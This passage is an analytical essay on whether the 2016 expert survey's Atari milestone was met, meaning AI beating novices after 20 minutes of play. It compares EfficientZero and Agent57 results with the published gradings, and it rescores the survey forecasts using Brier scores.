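3. Does success on 57 games extend to all Atari games? She thought it probably did for the Atari 2600. One worry was that researchers had developed their methods on these particular games for about eight years, so a different set might have needed different methods. That would matter only if a top lab needed more than a year to close the gap, which she doubted.
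4. Was anything else wrong with the result? She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks.

She concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible. That was early compared with the 2016 survey, whose median respondent had given it a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also counted the task as achieved. In late 2019, about half a year before the announcement, they had run their own survey of researchers, and the combined forecast still gave a 50% chance by 2024.

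Agent57 is almost no evidence about whether the Atari milestone was reached, because it needed 78 billion frames to beat the baseline on every game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play, more than a million times the 20 minutes allowed.

### Verdicts on the Atari milestone

The most favourable assessment came from a LessWrong commenter in 2021, soon after EfficientZero came out. The commenter took EfficientZero's average score after two hours of play, about 1.9 times the tester's, and divided it by six because 20 minutes is a sixth of two hours. This gave about 0.3 of the tester's score. The commenter thought a novice might plausibly score that much, and concluded that EfficientZero had possibly met the milestone already and, if not, was probably close.

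This calculation assumes that the system learns at a steady rate from the first minute. The commenter relied on a learning curve that looked roughly straight, but its axis ran to 220,000, which matches neither the 400,000 frames nor the 100,000 steps in two hours of play. The axis probably showed the number of updates to the networks, which need not be proportional to playing time. EfficientZero is also still exploring heavily after 20 minutes.

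Using the mean is a bigger problem, because the milestone requires success on half the games. Even if learning were steady, dividing EfficientZero's two-hour score on each game by 5.6, the more exact ratio, would leave it with at least 30% of the tester's level on only nine of the 26 games, four short of half. Its thirteenth-best game, Pong, would be at 21%. The argument therefore works only if a typical novice scores below about a fifth of the tester's level.

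Beginners in the 2017 experiment averaged less than that in their first game of Frostbite, but passed it within about five minutes. After 20 minutes, EfficientZero might have beaten complete beginners on half of the 26 games, but probably not beginners who had also practised for 20 minutes.

The choice of games also favours the machine, because the 26 games are relatively easy. They make up only 46% of the standard 57, so a system that beat novices on all of them would still need three more games to reach half.

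Later assessments did not count the milestone as reached. Zhang and colleagues list two tasks from the 2016 survey as achieved by January 2022, and the Atari milestone is not one of them. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023 and marked this one as unmet. Alexander did the same in June. Both warn that the grading is partly subjective. Levermore gives his reasons for this task in a separate appendix, and Alexander gives none in his article, only a cross in a table. Their verdicts are not independent, because they had compared gradings in an online discussion and ended up agreeing.

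Both also marked the professional-tester milestone as unmet, despite Agent57. Alexander's table describes that task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is harder than beating professional game testers, the survey's standard. The graders may have read the 20-minute task strictly too.

No verdict from after 2023 seems to exist. An online tracker that accompanies the February 2023 grading has a January 2024 column, but the entry for the Atari milestone is blank. None of these judges could have considered the language models of 2026.

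### Demonstrated or merely feasible?

To check whether a task had become "feasible" as the survey defined it, Levermore allowed labs one extra year. He reasoned that if a task was feasible 5.5 years after the survey, somebody should have achieved it publicly by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey.

Levermore acknowledges that his count of achieved tasks is probably conservative, because it misses any that labs could have done but didn't attempt or didn't report. In the online discussion, a reader objected that labs had perhaps never bothered with tasks such as beating people at Angry Birds. Levermore replied with a rough guess about four unmet tasks, including the Atari milestone. He gave a 40–50% chance that top labs would have achieved two of the four if they had tried for a year. If the tasks are independent and equally likely to be achieved, the chance for each is a little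 over one in three. He had thought about his guess for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on it, but it is much less negative than the "false" in his table.

Labs have little reason to attempt the Atari milestone. Researchers compare fast learners on the Atari 100k benchmark, so tuning a system for 20 minutes of play would not improve its standing. A proper test would also need beginners' scores on many games, and many runs of the system because its scores vary a lot from run to run. According to *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, written for a 2025 talk by the programmer John Carmack, a full game of Pitfall! lasts 20 minutes, so the system would get only one practice game.

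The lack of reports is still some evidence that no system reached the milestone. Every Atari 100k run includes a first 20 minutes of play, and a system that played well by then would probably have attracted attention.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their 2019 survey by asking when a task would be "achieved and made public". Answers to that question are easier to grade, but they depend on what labs choose to work on as well as on technical progress. Someone who thinks a task is easy but pointless should give an early date for feasibility and a late one for a public result.

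The extra year also leaves open whether the milestone was reached by mid-2026, ten years after the first survey. The survey's definition requires only that a top lab could build a system that meets the milestone within a year, so if one appears before mid-2027, the definition was probably met by mid-2026.

### How the reading changes the verdict

The table takes each unclear point in the question separately.

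| Point | Strict reading | Loose reading | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Has also practised for 20 minutes: probably unmet | Has never played the game: possibly met on easier games | Beginners' scores on more than four games |
| Games | Half of the standard 57, or of a random sample: not shown | Half of the 26 in Atari 100k: possibly met | Scores after 20 minutes on a large set of games |
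| Prior knowledge | No pretraining: not shown | General pretraining allowed: plausible by late 2026 | A 20-minute Atari test of the strongest language models |
| Feasibility | A public demonstration: unmet | Within a year's reach of a top lab: uncertain | A serious attempt by such a lab |

Nobody has met the milestone if every point is read strictly, but it was probably feasible by mid-2026 if every point is read loosely. EfficientZero may already have come close in 2021 when compared with people who had never played, and a top lab can now also use pretrained models, which learn the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than people do.

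The most natural reading lies between these extremes. The novice gets the same 20 minutes, the games are a fair sample, general pretraining is allowed, and the milestone only has to be something a top lab could do in a year. Whether it has been reached on that reading is unknown, mainly because it is unclear whether pretrained models can handle fast movement and timing.

### Scoring all 32 tasks

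Levermore also scored the 2016 forecasts as a whole, using the Brier score. For one forecast, this is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. He used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. To get a probability for 5.5 years after the survey, he took the highest of the three probabilities whose year had already passed. If even the 10% date was still ahead, he used 10%.

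His published table is enough to reconstruct the result.

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the penalty comes from the six tasks that AI achieved despite a forecast of 10%, each of which adds 0.81. Rounding makes some of these forecasts look worse than they were. For writing simple Python code, the median answers were a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, which implies about a 25% chance at 5.5 years, but rounding lowers this to 10%.

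Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and making every wait 1.5 times longer or shorter would have made the score worse. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random once and got a score of 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

The result is less impressive against a tougher comparison. He estimates that the experts expected about nine of the 32 tasks (28%) to have been achieved. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.216, almost exactly the experts' score. With this rounding, at least, there is little sign in the forecasts that the experts knew which tasks would come first.

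Whether the Atari milestone was met does not affect these results. Its median dates were 2, 5 and 10 years, so the forecast for 5.5 years is rounded to 50% and adds 0.25 either way. Without rounding, the gamma curve fitted to those medians gives about 56%, which scores 0.32 if the task was unmet and 0.19 if it was met.

Other verdicts affect the overall score more. After comments from readers, Levermore decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games, and this change alone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Accepting Grace's view of the professional-tester milestone would raise it further, to 0.24, because that task had a rounded forecast of 10%.

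### Scoring the forecasts for mid-2026

Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because the earliest of them, for ten years ahead, referred to 2026. That date has now passed, and the 90% forecast in the other framing was for the same date. The two groups' median answers can therefore be compared directly, along with the roughly 66% from averaging the two fitted curves.

| Forecast made in 2016 | Score if feasible by mid-2026 | Score if not |
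|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Fixed years: 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average of the curves: 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

It is uncertain whether a top lab could have reached the milestone. If *q* is the probability that one could have, the expected scores are 0.01*q* + 0.81(1 − *q*) for the 90% forecast and 0.36*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) for the 40% forecast. These are equal when *q* is 0.65, so the 90% forecast has the better expected score only if *q* is higher than that.

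Under the public-evidence rule, the 90% forecast is not yet due for scoring, because labs have until mid-2027 to produce a system. Until then, the milestone is scored on its 50% forecast. If no system appears by that date, the milestone's contribution to the score will rise from 0.25 to 0.81, even if no lab tried to build one.

A single outcome is weak evidence about skill, since even perfectly calibrated 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. The outcome still favours one of the two forecasts, and does so more strongly if the milestone was infeasible. Feasibility was 2.25 times as likely under the 90% forecast as under the 40% one, while infeasibility was six times as likely under the 40% forecast. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should end up 69% confident in the 90% forecast if the milestone was feasible, and 14% confident in it if not.

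The two groups were chosen at random and should have had similar expertise, so even a clear difference between their scores would mostly reflect how the question was framed. Scoring all 32 tasks in both framings would be a better test of the two framings. It would still amount to fewer than 32 independent trials, because one advance can settle several tasks at once, as ChatGPT did with five of them.
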